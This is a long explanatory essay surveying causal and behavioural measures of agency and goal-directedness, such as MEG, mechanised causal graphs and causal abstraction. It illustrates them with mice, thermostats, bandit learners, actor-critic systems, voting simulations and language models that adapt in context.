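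Leaving out the final goal doesn't always lower the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to a target only through some intermediate variables, those variables score at least as high as the target. On the ice, the mouse's choice is connected to the cheese only through the mouse's position, so the position must look at least as much like a goal as the cheese does. Similarly, the causal test labels the position a utility when the frame contains only the choice and the position. MacDermott and colleagues consider this useful in practice because evidence of a distant goal can appear in a system's much earlier behavior.

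MEG and the causal test can also give different results in the same frame. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse always goes right out of habit. If the frame includes only the mouse's choice and its position, the causal test finds no agent, because the mouse doesn't adapt when the ice changes. But MEG gives the maximum score of 0.69, because a preference for the right-hand square predicts every move. MEG uses only what the mouse does under present conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might fix it.

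### Why the system's own actions are left out

If the targets could include the system's own actions, almost anything would look goal-directed. For any policy without randomness, someone could write a utility function that gives 1 for whatever the system does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The policy would be uniquely optimal for that function and get the maximum score. A mouse that walked in pointless circles would appear to have the goal of walking in those circles. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

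MEG avoids this problem by letting the experimenter restrict the targets to variables other than actions, such as the states of the environment. The utility function then can't just list the system's moves and has to predict them from their consequences. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Their own solution depends on the choice of variables, which also makes the measure relative to a frame.

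If an experimenter leaves out a variable that a system is strongly directed towards, the system's score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change if the experimenter merges or splits the values of a variable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean the system isn't goal-directed.

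Their experiments show that the choice of candidate goal also matters when the variables stay the same. In a simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal region at the far end of a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. Measured against the actual reward, the best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square long but only 18.9 when it was four squares long, because more policies do well on an easier task. The second policy scored 35.4 when measured against the utility function that best predicted it, which was found using a neural network. This policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like strong pursuit of a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

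### Later work on the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but they point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there. If the score measures evidence, this is a weak objection, because a grid without cheese can't provide evidence that a mouse wants cheese.

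In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy is to move at random, which predicts the mouse's move no better than guessing. Under the definition of MEG, the score is therefore 0 whether or not the modeller counts the mouse's choice as affecting the outcome, although Rajcic and Søgaard think this may change the result.

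Rajcic and Søgaard have a better objection, which is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. Each description suggests different target variables, and behaviour in one setting may fit several descriptions equally well. The grid experiment supports this objection, because the best-fitting goal there was narrower than the real one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and can't be used to identify an objective property of the system.

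*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the same relativity as a strength. It argues that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because the candidate goals are stated, in response to critics who sometimes complain that attributing goals is only a matter of interpretation. Both papers can accept that the score is a definite number once the decisions, targets and environment are fixed, but they differ over how much can be learned from it about the system itself.

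Researchers who study language models usually avoid the problem by setting the goal themselves. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities to complete a given task, and finds that most are not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves through grids with the shortest route to a goal square. These methods can show how well a model pursues the goal researchers chose, but a model could do badly because it was pursuing a different one.

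MacDermott and colleagues hope that reverse-engineering a neural network might one day reveal which variables it is directed towards, so that researchers needn't guess them. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this because of a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit that the classifiers may have been at fault. Networks that sort points are also a poor stand-in for a system that acts on its surroundings, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method could work for agents.

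## What counts as the decision rule and what counts as the behaviour

Two experimenters can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Suppose a mouse goes right one week and left the next. One experimenter says that its decision rule changed. The other says that it followed the same rule throughout ("go where the cheese smells strongest") and that only its behaviour changed. The test identifies agents by changes in their decision rules, so the second experimenter will not find one.

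Besides choosing variables, the experimenter has to divide them into object-level variables and mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism variable. They give two models of a mouse that can see its cheese, one with mechanism variables and one without. They regard the two as essentially the same causal model, but the test in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables.

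Algorithm 1 requires a mechanism for every object-level variable, so it would stop with an error if the model had no mechanisms. But the objection still holds, because an experimenter who gives every variable a mechanism can still change the verdict by dividing the same facts differently.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches on the new unit, which makes the room colder and so stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have made the thermostat switch on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together,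 as an agent.

Swapping the heater after the thermostat leaves the factory tests the device, while swapping it before anyone designs the thermostat also tests the designers. The two tests can use the same object-level variables (the temperature, whether the unit is on, and the temperature afterwards), but they differ in when the experimenter intervenes.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, in the same way. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it will usually keep doing what it learned even if its actions start to have different effects. The frozen policy is therefore generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. A frozen policy can still pursue a goal very well in the conditions it was trained for, so they think that anyone looking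 for goal-directed behaviour often needs to include the process that created the policy.

The drawback of including the creation process is that almost anything people make on purpose then counts as part of an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent. But if a plumber cut the rock to fit, the rock and its creation process pass the test together, because the plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Only the plumber adapts, so the result is no reason to think that the rock has a goal.

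### Where the recommender's predictions came from

A component's history can also matter when it is not an agent. In the recommendation system from *Discovering Agents*, the predicted clicks are a utility for the system that chooses content. How the engineers obtained these predictions affects whether they change when content influences people's opinions differently.

The predictions respond if the engineers trained the predictor on records of past users, but not if they calculated clicks from a user's original opinions, ignoring how recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Everitt and the other researchers who called the system safe in 2021 had the second method in mind. The game graph they published fits both methods, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the system adapts to its influence on people.

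The model of the user is also hard to classify. One critic of *Discovering Agents* points out that the model represents how a person's preferences work, so it looks like a mechanism, but it appears among the object-level variables because the recommender uses it as an input.

Confusing a system's decision rule with its behaviour in a causal diagram can mislead readers about what the system knows. An earlier paper by Eric Langlois and Everitt, on AI systems whose actions a human can override, drew the system's policy as an object-level variable, with an arrow from the override to the policy. A reader could take this to mean that the system sees whether a human will override it before it acts. Kenton and colleagues instead treated the policy as a mechanism variable, so the arrow means only that the system adapts its rule to the way humans tend to override it.

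### Three policies with fixed weights

Another reader of the paper proposed three cases in which a system's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) stay fixed.

The simplest example is a policy trained in a row of three squares with the cheese always on the left, so that it learned to go left every time. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the right, the policy still goes left, so it isn't an agent. The verdict changes only if the experimenter includes training in the test, because a policy trained with the cheese on the right would have learned to go right.

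Now suppose the policy can see the cheese and has learned to go towards it. If the share of rounds with the cheese on the left falls from 90% to 10%, so does the policy's share of left moves. The reader thought it right to call this policy an agent. But if the location of the cheese is an object-level variable that the policy takes as an input, its rule is "go to the side with the cheese" both before and after the change, so the test finds no agent.

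To find an agent, the experimenter has to treat the cheese's location as part of the mechanism that determines which moves earn cheese, and treat how often the policy goes left as its rule. The rule now responds when the cheese moves. The response must also disappear when the policy's moves make no difference. If the experimenter arranges this by putting cheese on both sides or on neither, a policy that goes left by default in both situations will not respond, so it counts as an agent. But if the experimenter can also leave the cheese in view on one side while scoring every move as a success, the policy will keep following the visible cheese. The response then remains, so the policy does not count as an agent under the test.

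Reversing the controls would be a harder test. If choosing left moved the policy right, the policy would go the wrong way in every round and never correct itself.

The reader's last case is a language model acting in a simulated world. Someone lowers the strength of gravity, and the model observes the change, reasons about it and moves differently. It does this in its context, the text it can currently draw on, which includes a record of what it has done and seen. It might also cope with reversed controls, because it could learn from the results of its moves.

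If its rule is the fixed function that turns a whole context into an action, lowering gravity changes the function's input and leaves the rule alone, so there is no agent. If its rule is how it acts in a given situation after everything it has seen so far, the context is part of the mechanism. The rule then changes with gravity, and the model can count as an agent. The verdicts for all three cases are:

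| System | Rule is the fixed function from inputs to actions | Rule is how the system acts after what it has seen | Rule is whatever training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | No agent | No agent | Agent |
| Sees the cheese | No agent | Agent, if the response disappears as required | Agent |
| Language model | No agent | Agent, if it adapts in context and the response disappears as required | Agent |

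Formal definitions leave open what counts as the decision rule and what counts as the behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues represent mechanisms as parameters, which they consider more natural for AI systems whose strategies come from models such as neural networks. If the parameters are the weights, a language model with fixed weights, considered apart from its training, can't be a non-trivial agent because its parameters never respond to anything. If the modeller also counts the context as a parameter, the same language model could qualify.

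### Reflexes and ants

Engineers know which parts of a neural network are the weights. In the comments under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey argued that physical systems in general have no such labels. To apply the test to a physical system, an experimenter has to know what counts as a policy, and Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one.

The experimenter also has to know what the policy is responding to. An action's effects come after it, so they can influence the action only through something that represents them beforehand, such as a memory or a prediction. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition is more useful for showing how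 hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

Everitt agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but thought that a repeated game provides a natural one. People would have evolved a different reflex under other conditions, so Everitt attributed the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution". Everitt compared the reflex to a thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers, and gave the same answer for the ant.

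Carey asked whether the reflex itself counts as a policy, but Everitt's reply was about the reflex together with the evolution that produced it. Everitt seems to have noticed the difference, and suggested a further category of "proper agents", which are agents in their own right and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

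Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed. The category needs a boundary between a system and the process that made it. A language model that adapts in context needs no further training to do it, so it seems to qualify for the same reason a human does. The boundary is less clear for a child, whose years of learning could count either as adaptation or as part of the process that creates the adult.

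### A repeated bandit

The natural division that Everitt had in mind comes from an appendix to *Discovering Agents*. It concerns a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines. Each option is called an arm. Kenton and colleagues start with two rounds and turn them into a single mechanised graph:

1. They draw the arm and the reward in each round, along with their mechanisms, which are the learner's policy and the payout odds. The policy in round 2 depends on the arm and reward in round 1. This puts arrows from object-level variables into a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 doesn't allow.
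2. They marginalise the arm and reward from round 1. The odds in round 1 used to affect the later policy through the reward, and now have a direct arrow to it.
3. They merge the two policies into one mechanism and the two sets of odds into another. Observing the merged policy means observing it in round 2, while intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

The result has a terminal arrow from the odds to the policy, so Algorithm 2 labels the arm a decision and the reward a utility.

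A very simple learner shows what the construction does. Suppose it picks an arm at random in round 1, and in round 2 repeats its choice if it was paid and switches if it wasn't. If arm A pays with probability a and arm B with probability b, its chance of choosing A in round 2 is:

½a + ½(1 − b)

When A pays 80% of the time and B pays 20%, this chance is 0.8. If the experimenter swaps the odds, it falls to 0.2, so the policy responds to the odds. If both arms pay with the same probability r, the choice of arm no longer affects the chance of a payout, and the policy's chance is ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½ for any r. The policy then no longer responds to the odds, as a terminal arrow requires, so the system counts as an agent under the test.

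But the same learner can also be modelled with the previous arm and reward as inputs to its choice. Its rule is then "repeat the arm if it was rewarded, otherwise switch", which is the same for all odds, so the test finds no agent. The appendix avoids this result by marginalising the first round, which makes the learner's memory part of its mechanism.

### Rounds and timescales

The construction needs a situation that repeats, with the same odds each time and learning only between rounds, so the experimenter has to define a round. For a language model, a round could be one action within a conversation. Earlier actions and their results are then earlier rounds, and marginalising them makes the context part of the mechanism. If a round is instead a whole conversation, and the model starts each one with an empty context, nothing carries over between rounds, and everything the model learns within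 a conversation is behaviour produced by a fixed rule. The "natural" division between rule and behaviour therefore depends on how long the experimenter thinks a round lasts. A choice that someone makes only once in a lifetime has no earlier rounds.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, developed the bandit idea into a general theory. Ånestrand models a system after its learning has settled, and requires a decision rule to have stopped changing by then. A mechanism that never settles is better modelled as an object-level variable with a constant mechanism of its own, so a person whose decision rule keeps changing would count as part of the environment.

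The simple bandit learner fails this requirement. With odds of 80% and 20%, it chooses A in 80% of rounds in the long run, but it never stops switching. An experimenter who measures its rule by its long-run share of choices, as Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring mechanisms, will see the rule respond to the odds and conclude that the learner is an agent. Under Ånestrand's requirement, the choice to repeat or switch is ordinary behaviour, and the learner is not an agent. A learner that tracked each arm's average payout and eventually settled on the better one would meet both standards.

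The number of agents can also depend on whether a learner's rule is treated as a mechanism or an object-level variable. Ånestrand considers a system with two learners, each with a rule that changes as it learns. If both rules are treated as mechanisms, the experimenter looks for outcomes in which both settle down, and may find two agents. If one rule is treated as an object-level variable, there may be outcomes in which only the other learner settles down, leaving one agent and a changeable environment. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible set of agents requires considering every way of dividing the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables.

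If a person's memories are object-level variables, their policy may hardly change over the years, because they keep using those memories in much the same way. But they also keep forming new memories, so the system as a whole never stabilises. Ånestrand suggests that the theory may still be useful when change is slow enough.

The critic who questioned the place of the user model also objects that people, and other agents that can reflect and plan, may change their policy after a single event. Someone who gets food poisoning at a restaurant may never eat there again. The meal is an object-level event, so if it changes the person's rule, there is an arrow from the meal to the rule, which Algorithm 1 forbids. A modeller can remove the arrow by giving the person a constant rule, such as "avoid places that have made me ill", with the meal as an input. But then the rule no longer changes, which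 may remove the evidence that the person is an agent. The critic adds that other people anticipate such sudden changes. For example, a restaurant owner who expects one bad meal to lose a customer for good will be more careful in the kitchen.

The same critic thinks a mechanism is just a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, and advise that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on every mechanism. This requirement limits where the test applies. In a computer simulation, an experimenter can replace a policy by loading different weights. With an ant, the experimenter can change the surroundings but can't easily install a new rule for when to fight. Yet Algorithm 1 requires the experimenter to hold the ant's rule fixed while checking how other mechanisms respond.

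*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, proposes separate mechanism interventions for different timescales, which would also measure how quickly a system adapts. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat at once, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. The thermostat would adapt over the years it takes to design a new model, but not over an afternoon. Two experimenters could accept both results and still disagree about which timescale makes something an agent.

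### Fixed weights and changed consequences

The choice of timescale matters for language models only if they adapt while their weights stay fixed. Recent experiments show that they can learn a good deal this way. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. Each environment had a series of related tasks, such as fixing problems in one code library or repairing queries to one database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task.

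With fixed weights and no record of earlier tasks, the model's average success rate was 28.8%. Keeping earlier attempts and their outcomes in its context raised this to 49.4%. Also updating the weights by reinforcement learning raised it only to 51.6%. An experimenter who treats the context as an input and the weights as the rule would therefore count most of this improvement as a change in behaviour under an unchanged rule.

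That study kept its environments the same, however, so it doesn't show whether the model would adapt if its actions began to have different effects. With past attempts in its context, the model looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. A model that relies on experience in this way could be slow to notice a change.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a more direct test of Centaur, a language model trained on data from human psychology experiments, in a two-armed bandit problem. One arm gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds reversed after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the arm that had become worse. The shift varied widely between runs, and some runs showed no reversal.

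Slow adaptation can look like no adaptation in an experiment this short. Suppose a learner picks the better arm for 50 trials and gets paid 40 times. After the reversal, that arm pays one time in five. If the learner weights every trial equally, the arm's average payout falls to one half only after another 50 trials, when (40 + 10) / 100 = 0.5, and by then the experiment is over. Centaur is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because it was trained to behave like human participants.

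Old experience can cause other problems. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from their context while conditions change, describes models that keep imitating behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. A long record can outweigh new evidence, and a summary of the record can omit the observations that show something has changed.

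The survey also describes tests that rearrange the effects of a system's actions at a known moment, and others that measure how long the system takes to readapt. Rearranging the effects is very close to the mechanism intervention that the causal test requires. A language model that recovered quickly would have adapted to the new effects without any change to its weights. It could then count as an agent if the experimenter had treated its context as part of the decision rule, but not if the context was treated as an input.

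## When a coarser causal model is faithful to a finer one

A causal test for agents can give different results on two models, even when one is just a less detailed version of the other and both seem accurate. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the actor-critic, a common design for reinforcement-learning systems.

### Three graphs of one system

In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The action affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the actor makes only one choice. Its utility is the predicted reward for the action it takes. The critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction, measured as minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward.

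Suppose the actions are left and right, and the state can be good or bad. The good state brings a reward 80% of the time, and the bad state does so 20% of the time. Going right leads to the good state 90% of the time, and going left does so 30% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for right and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for left, so the actor goes right.

If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's predictions swap and the actor goes left. But if the experimenter also holds the predictions at their old values, the actor keeps going right, because its utility depends only on the predictions. The critic's rule therefore responds to how actions affect the state, and the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule. The test classifies the actor and the critic as agents, and the state and the reward as chance variables.

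Safety researchers want to know whether such a system has an incentive to influence the state, which might include people's opinions. Their criterion for graphs with one agent is that the agent can have this incentive only if the state lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility.

The coarser frame contains only the action, the state and the reward. The action is a decision, the reward is its utility, and the state lies between them, so there is an incentive according to the criterion. This fits the system's behavior, since it changes its action when the action's effects on the state change.

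The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that someone could draw a plausible graph in which only the critic is an agent. In that graph, the critic's prediction doesn't affect its accuracy through the state, so under the criterion there is no incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues consider this conclusion wrong because, for practical purposes, the system does try to influence the state. Running the test would have prevented the mistake, since it labels the actor's choice a decision.

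| Graph | Agents | Does the criterion find an incentive to influence the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic are both agents | 2 | Not for either one alone, and it does not cover their joint influence |
| Only the critic is an agent | 1 | No, which is a mistake |
| Action, state and reward only | 1 | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues call the three-variable graph an accurate but less detailed description of the system. They do not argue for this, and the critic-only graph also looked reasonable. The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to check whether a less detailed graph is accurate.

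### Intervening and coarsening in either order

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a condition for two causal models to describe the same system at different levels of detail. In one of its examples, a detailed model of a gas covers the motion of every molecule, while a coarse model covers only temperature and pressure.

A physicist has two ways to predict what heating the gas will do. One is to work out how heating changes the motion of the molecules, then calculate the new temperature and pressure. The other is to translate the heating into an intervention on the coarse model and use only that model. The coarse model is faithful if both methods always give the same answer.

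The definition uses two mappings. One, written τ, turns detailed values into coarse values, and the other, ω, turns detailed interventions into coarse interventions. For every allowed intervention i, the probabilities must satisfy:

τ(P_detailed under i) = P_coarse under ω(i)

Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that it refers to something an experimenter could do. If one detailed intervention adds to another, as when someone removes a second light bulb after the first, their coarse versions must preserve that relationship. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without this requirement, a system with no intervention could correspond to a coarse model with one.

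Total cholesterol is too coarse a variable for a faithful causal model of heart disease. Some trials of diets that changed total cholesterol found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective. If each unit of LDL adds one point of risk and each unit of HDL removes one, raising the total by 10 units could add 10 points or remove 10, depending on the diet. No model that uses only the total can predict both effects correctly.

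A causal model that uses averages can be faithful to a more detailed one when the detailed causes have equal total effects. Suppose a house has two rooms and two heaters. Each heater warms its own room by 3 degrees per unit of power and the other room by 1 degree. The average temperature then rises by 4 degrees for each unit of average power, however the power is divided between the heaters. If one heater were more efficient, the average power would no longer be enough to predict the average temperature.

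In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) distinguish two ways to merge the values of a variable. Low, medium and high flames on the gas grill can be merged into a single value, "on", if they all cook the meat equally well. They can also be merged if the causes of the flame affect only whether it is on, and not how likely each level is when it is on. The test for agents could invalidate this second kind of merging, because it changes how variables depend on their causes and so could change those likelihoods.

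Whether a coarse model is faithful also depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable keeps the model faithful if the variable affects nothing else, or if the graph has no loops and nobody intervenes on the variable. A grill model that leaves out the flame therefore works until someone intervenes on the flame, for example by lighting kerosene.

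### Matches that are too easy

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition accepts too much. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has only one possible outcome, matching the two outcomes is enough to satisfy the definition, even if the models describe unrelated systems.

Allowing more interventions doesn't always solve the problem. In one model, a switch controls a lamp, and in another, the two are unconnected. Experimenters may set only the switch in the first model, but in the second they must set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off. The results always match, so each model counts as a faithful version of the other, even though the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

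Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving the mapping of interventions from the mapping of values. In the lamp example, the values stay the same, so setting only the switch in one model must correspond to setting only the switch in the other, and the models no longer match. Beckers and Halpern also require the match to hold under all background conditions, and every coarse state to have a detailed counterpart.

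An abstraction is strong if the coarse model gives correct results for every intervention on its own variables, and for every detailed intervention that the value mapping can translate. Some useful models don't meet this standard. For example, a physicist might replace an object's velocity, height and mass with its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves any pair of energies possible, so it translates into no intervention on the coarse model. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The energy model is still faithful if nobody changes the mass on its own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) nevertheless treats a coarse model that allows all interventions on its variables as the ordinary case.

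Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable also summarises a separate group of detailed variables. The two conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from a few technical exceptions, but Englberger and Dhami describe strong abstractions that are not.

### Adding agents

Because agents adapt to interventions, a coarse model that contains them must also predict how they adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the definition to cover this, using three kinds of mapping:

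- A variable alignment matches each coarse variable with its own group of detailed variables. The groups can't overlap, and the coarse model leaves out any detailed variable that belongs to no group.
- Value mappings calculate the value of each coarse variable from the values in its group.
- Intervention mappings translate settings of the detailed mechanisms in a group into a setting of the coarse mechanism. They don't have to cover every detailed setting.

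The coarse model M\* is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed model M if, for every intervention y that the mappings cover:

P_S(M; y)(τ(V)) = P_S(M\*; ω(y))(V\*)

Here V and V\* are the detailed and coarse object-level variables. S(M; y) is the set of solutions to the detailed model after the intervention, meaning the combinations of mechanisms that are mutually consistent once every agent has adapted. There may be several solutions, so the equation compares sets of probability distributions. The equation must also hold when there is no intervention. The abstraction is strong if every setting of every coarse mechanism has a detailed counterpart.

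This definition can show that two agents can't be modelled as one. Suppose two friends each choose a café without talking to each other. Both get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the ordinary one, and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the ordinary café, neither gains by going elsewhere alone. The detailed model therefore has two solutions, one for each café. The coarse model has a single agent who chooses for both friends and would always send them to the good café, so it has only one solution and doesn't meet the definition.

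Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that the result depends on how the agents reason. If each friend assumed the other would adapt, both would go to the good café and the one-agent model would be valid. Algorithm 2 would group the friends together whether or not they reasoned this way, just as it groups the person and the robot in the assistance game.

### Why the actor-critic can count as one agent

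The coarse actor-critic model contains only the action, the state and the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues justify it with their Proposition 17, which states that it is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed model and that its single agent maximises reward. The mappings leave the values and mechanisms of these three variables unchanged, and drop the critic's predictions and the two original utilities.

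The proof compares what the models do after an intervention. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that actions 0 and 1 lead to the good state, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in the bad and good states. In the detailed model, the critic predicts this reward for each action a:

s_a r₁ + (1 − s_a) r₀

The actor then chooses the action with the higher prediction. The coarse model has no critic, but its agent chooses the action with the higher expected reward, which is given by the same formula. Ties go to action 1 in both models. An experimenter who changes the four chances will therefore see the same action, state and reward probabilities in both models.

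The coarse model includes the critic's work in the agent's decision rule, just as a model that leaves out the blueprint includes the designer's choices in the thermometer's mechanism. This is also the main limit on what the coarse model can predict. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always predicted a high reward for going left, the actor would go left whatever the effects, but the coarse model couldn't represent the tampering because it has no mechanism for the critic.

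The result also relies on the critic predicting correctly for both actions, which its utility doesn't guarantee. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.38 for left but wrongly predicts 0.30 for right, where the true figure is 0.74. The actor then goes left. The critic's accuracy depends only on its prediction for the action taken, so it can't improve, and neither part has a reason to change. The system earns 0.38 on average, while a single agent maximising reward would earn 0.74. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this case by writing the correct predictions into the critic's equation. A critic that learned by trial and error would learn the correct prediction for right only if the actor went right often enough.

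When predictions are accurate, the detailed and coarse models are both correct, even though the detailed model has two agents and treats the reward as a chance variable, while the coarse model has one agent and treats the reward as its utility. In both models, the system will change its action if the action's effects on the state change. The models differ only in which agents are responsible for this response. Researchers can therefore apply the single-agent criterion to the coarse model and correctly conclude that the system has an incentive to influence the state.

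### Modelling a country as an agent

A coarse model may also be useful when it is only nearly faithful. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) developed ways to measure how far a coarse model is from exactly matching a finer one. Jørgensen and colleagues use this idea in a simulation to test how well a model with one agent per country can replace a model of all the voters.

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's pollution and Q is the world's total, each of its citizens has the utility:

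aq − bq² − dQ²

The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. The interventions reduce citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, the outcome is an equilibrium among all the citizens. In the coarse model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country does best where the slope of its utility is zero, which gives:

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

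So α represents how much the country wants to pollute, and δ how strongly it cuts back when the world's total rises.

Jørgensen and colleagues estimated each country's δ by linear regression, using interventions that affected only citizens of other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict every country's α from the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences, and tested the result on 500 other interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention.

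They compared three voting systems. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The table gives the average absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

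| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The researchers knew in advance that the country model is exact for VCG voting, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of the same form. The remaining error must therefore come from fitting the model. The country model is not guaranteed to be exact for median voting. A country does what its median citizen wants, but a different citizen may become the median when other countries pollute more.

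The low error for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. Once δ is fixed, any set of pollution levels is an equilibrium for some choice of α, namely α = 2(q + δQ) for each country. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any voting system that doesn't involve chance, even one in which countries polluted more when their citizens wanted less. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores the interventions. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, so the model could explain a country's reaction to its neighbours only through δ.

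The fitted model does poorly on the random dictator because it leaves out which citizen was drawn. Once the draw has taken place, each country does exactly what one citizen wants, so a model that included the draw could represent all five countries perfectly as agents. The poor result therefore doesn't mean that these countries contain no agents.

### Several faithful models of the same system

Faithfulness rules out total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and the treatment of the two friends as one agent who picks the best café. But more than one model is often faithful. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among faithful models, and write that "There is no such thing as a 'correct' model".

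The actor-critic system has at least one other faithful model, which leaves out the state and keeps only the action and the reward. The reward's mechanism then gives the chance of a reward for each action, 0.38 for left and 0.74 for right. By the same calculation as before, the agent in this model makes the same choices as the original system. But the model can't be used to ask whether the system has an incentive to influence the state, because the state isn't in it. That question requires a more detailed model, even though the smaller one predicts its own variables just as well.

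Many more coarse models count as faithful if modellers can use any mapping between the coarse and fine variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if researchers may translate the network's internal state into new variables in any way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also proves that such mappings always exist. In its experiments, complicated mappings matched even networks that couldn't do a task to algorithms for that task.

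Jørgensen and colleagues' definition is less permissive because each coarse variable must have its own group of detailed variables. Within that limit, they do not restrict how interventions translate, and they think any further restrictions should depend on the context. This freedom causes no problem for the actor-critic, since the mappings leave every value unchanged. In the voting simulation, however, the translation is a neural network with 1,000 inputs, and part of the coarse model's success may come from that network rather than from the countries behaving like agents.

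## Whether coarse-graining can create or erase an agent

The actor-critic has two agents in the detailed model and one in the coarse model. In the comments under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton said he expected, but had not proved, that coarse-graining in general might change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether there is an agent at all. In the paper, Kenton and colleagues are more cautious and warn that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the test discovers agents.

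If the expectation is right, an experimenter could save work by screening a large system with a few coarse variables and adding detail only if they found an agent.

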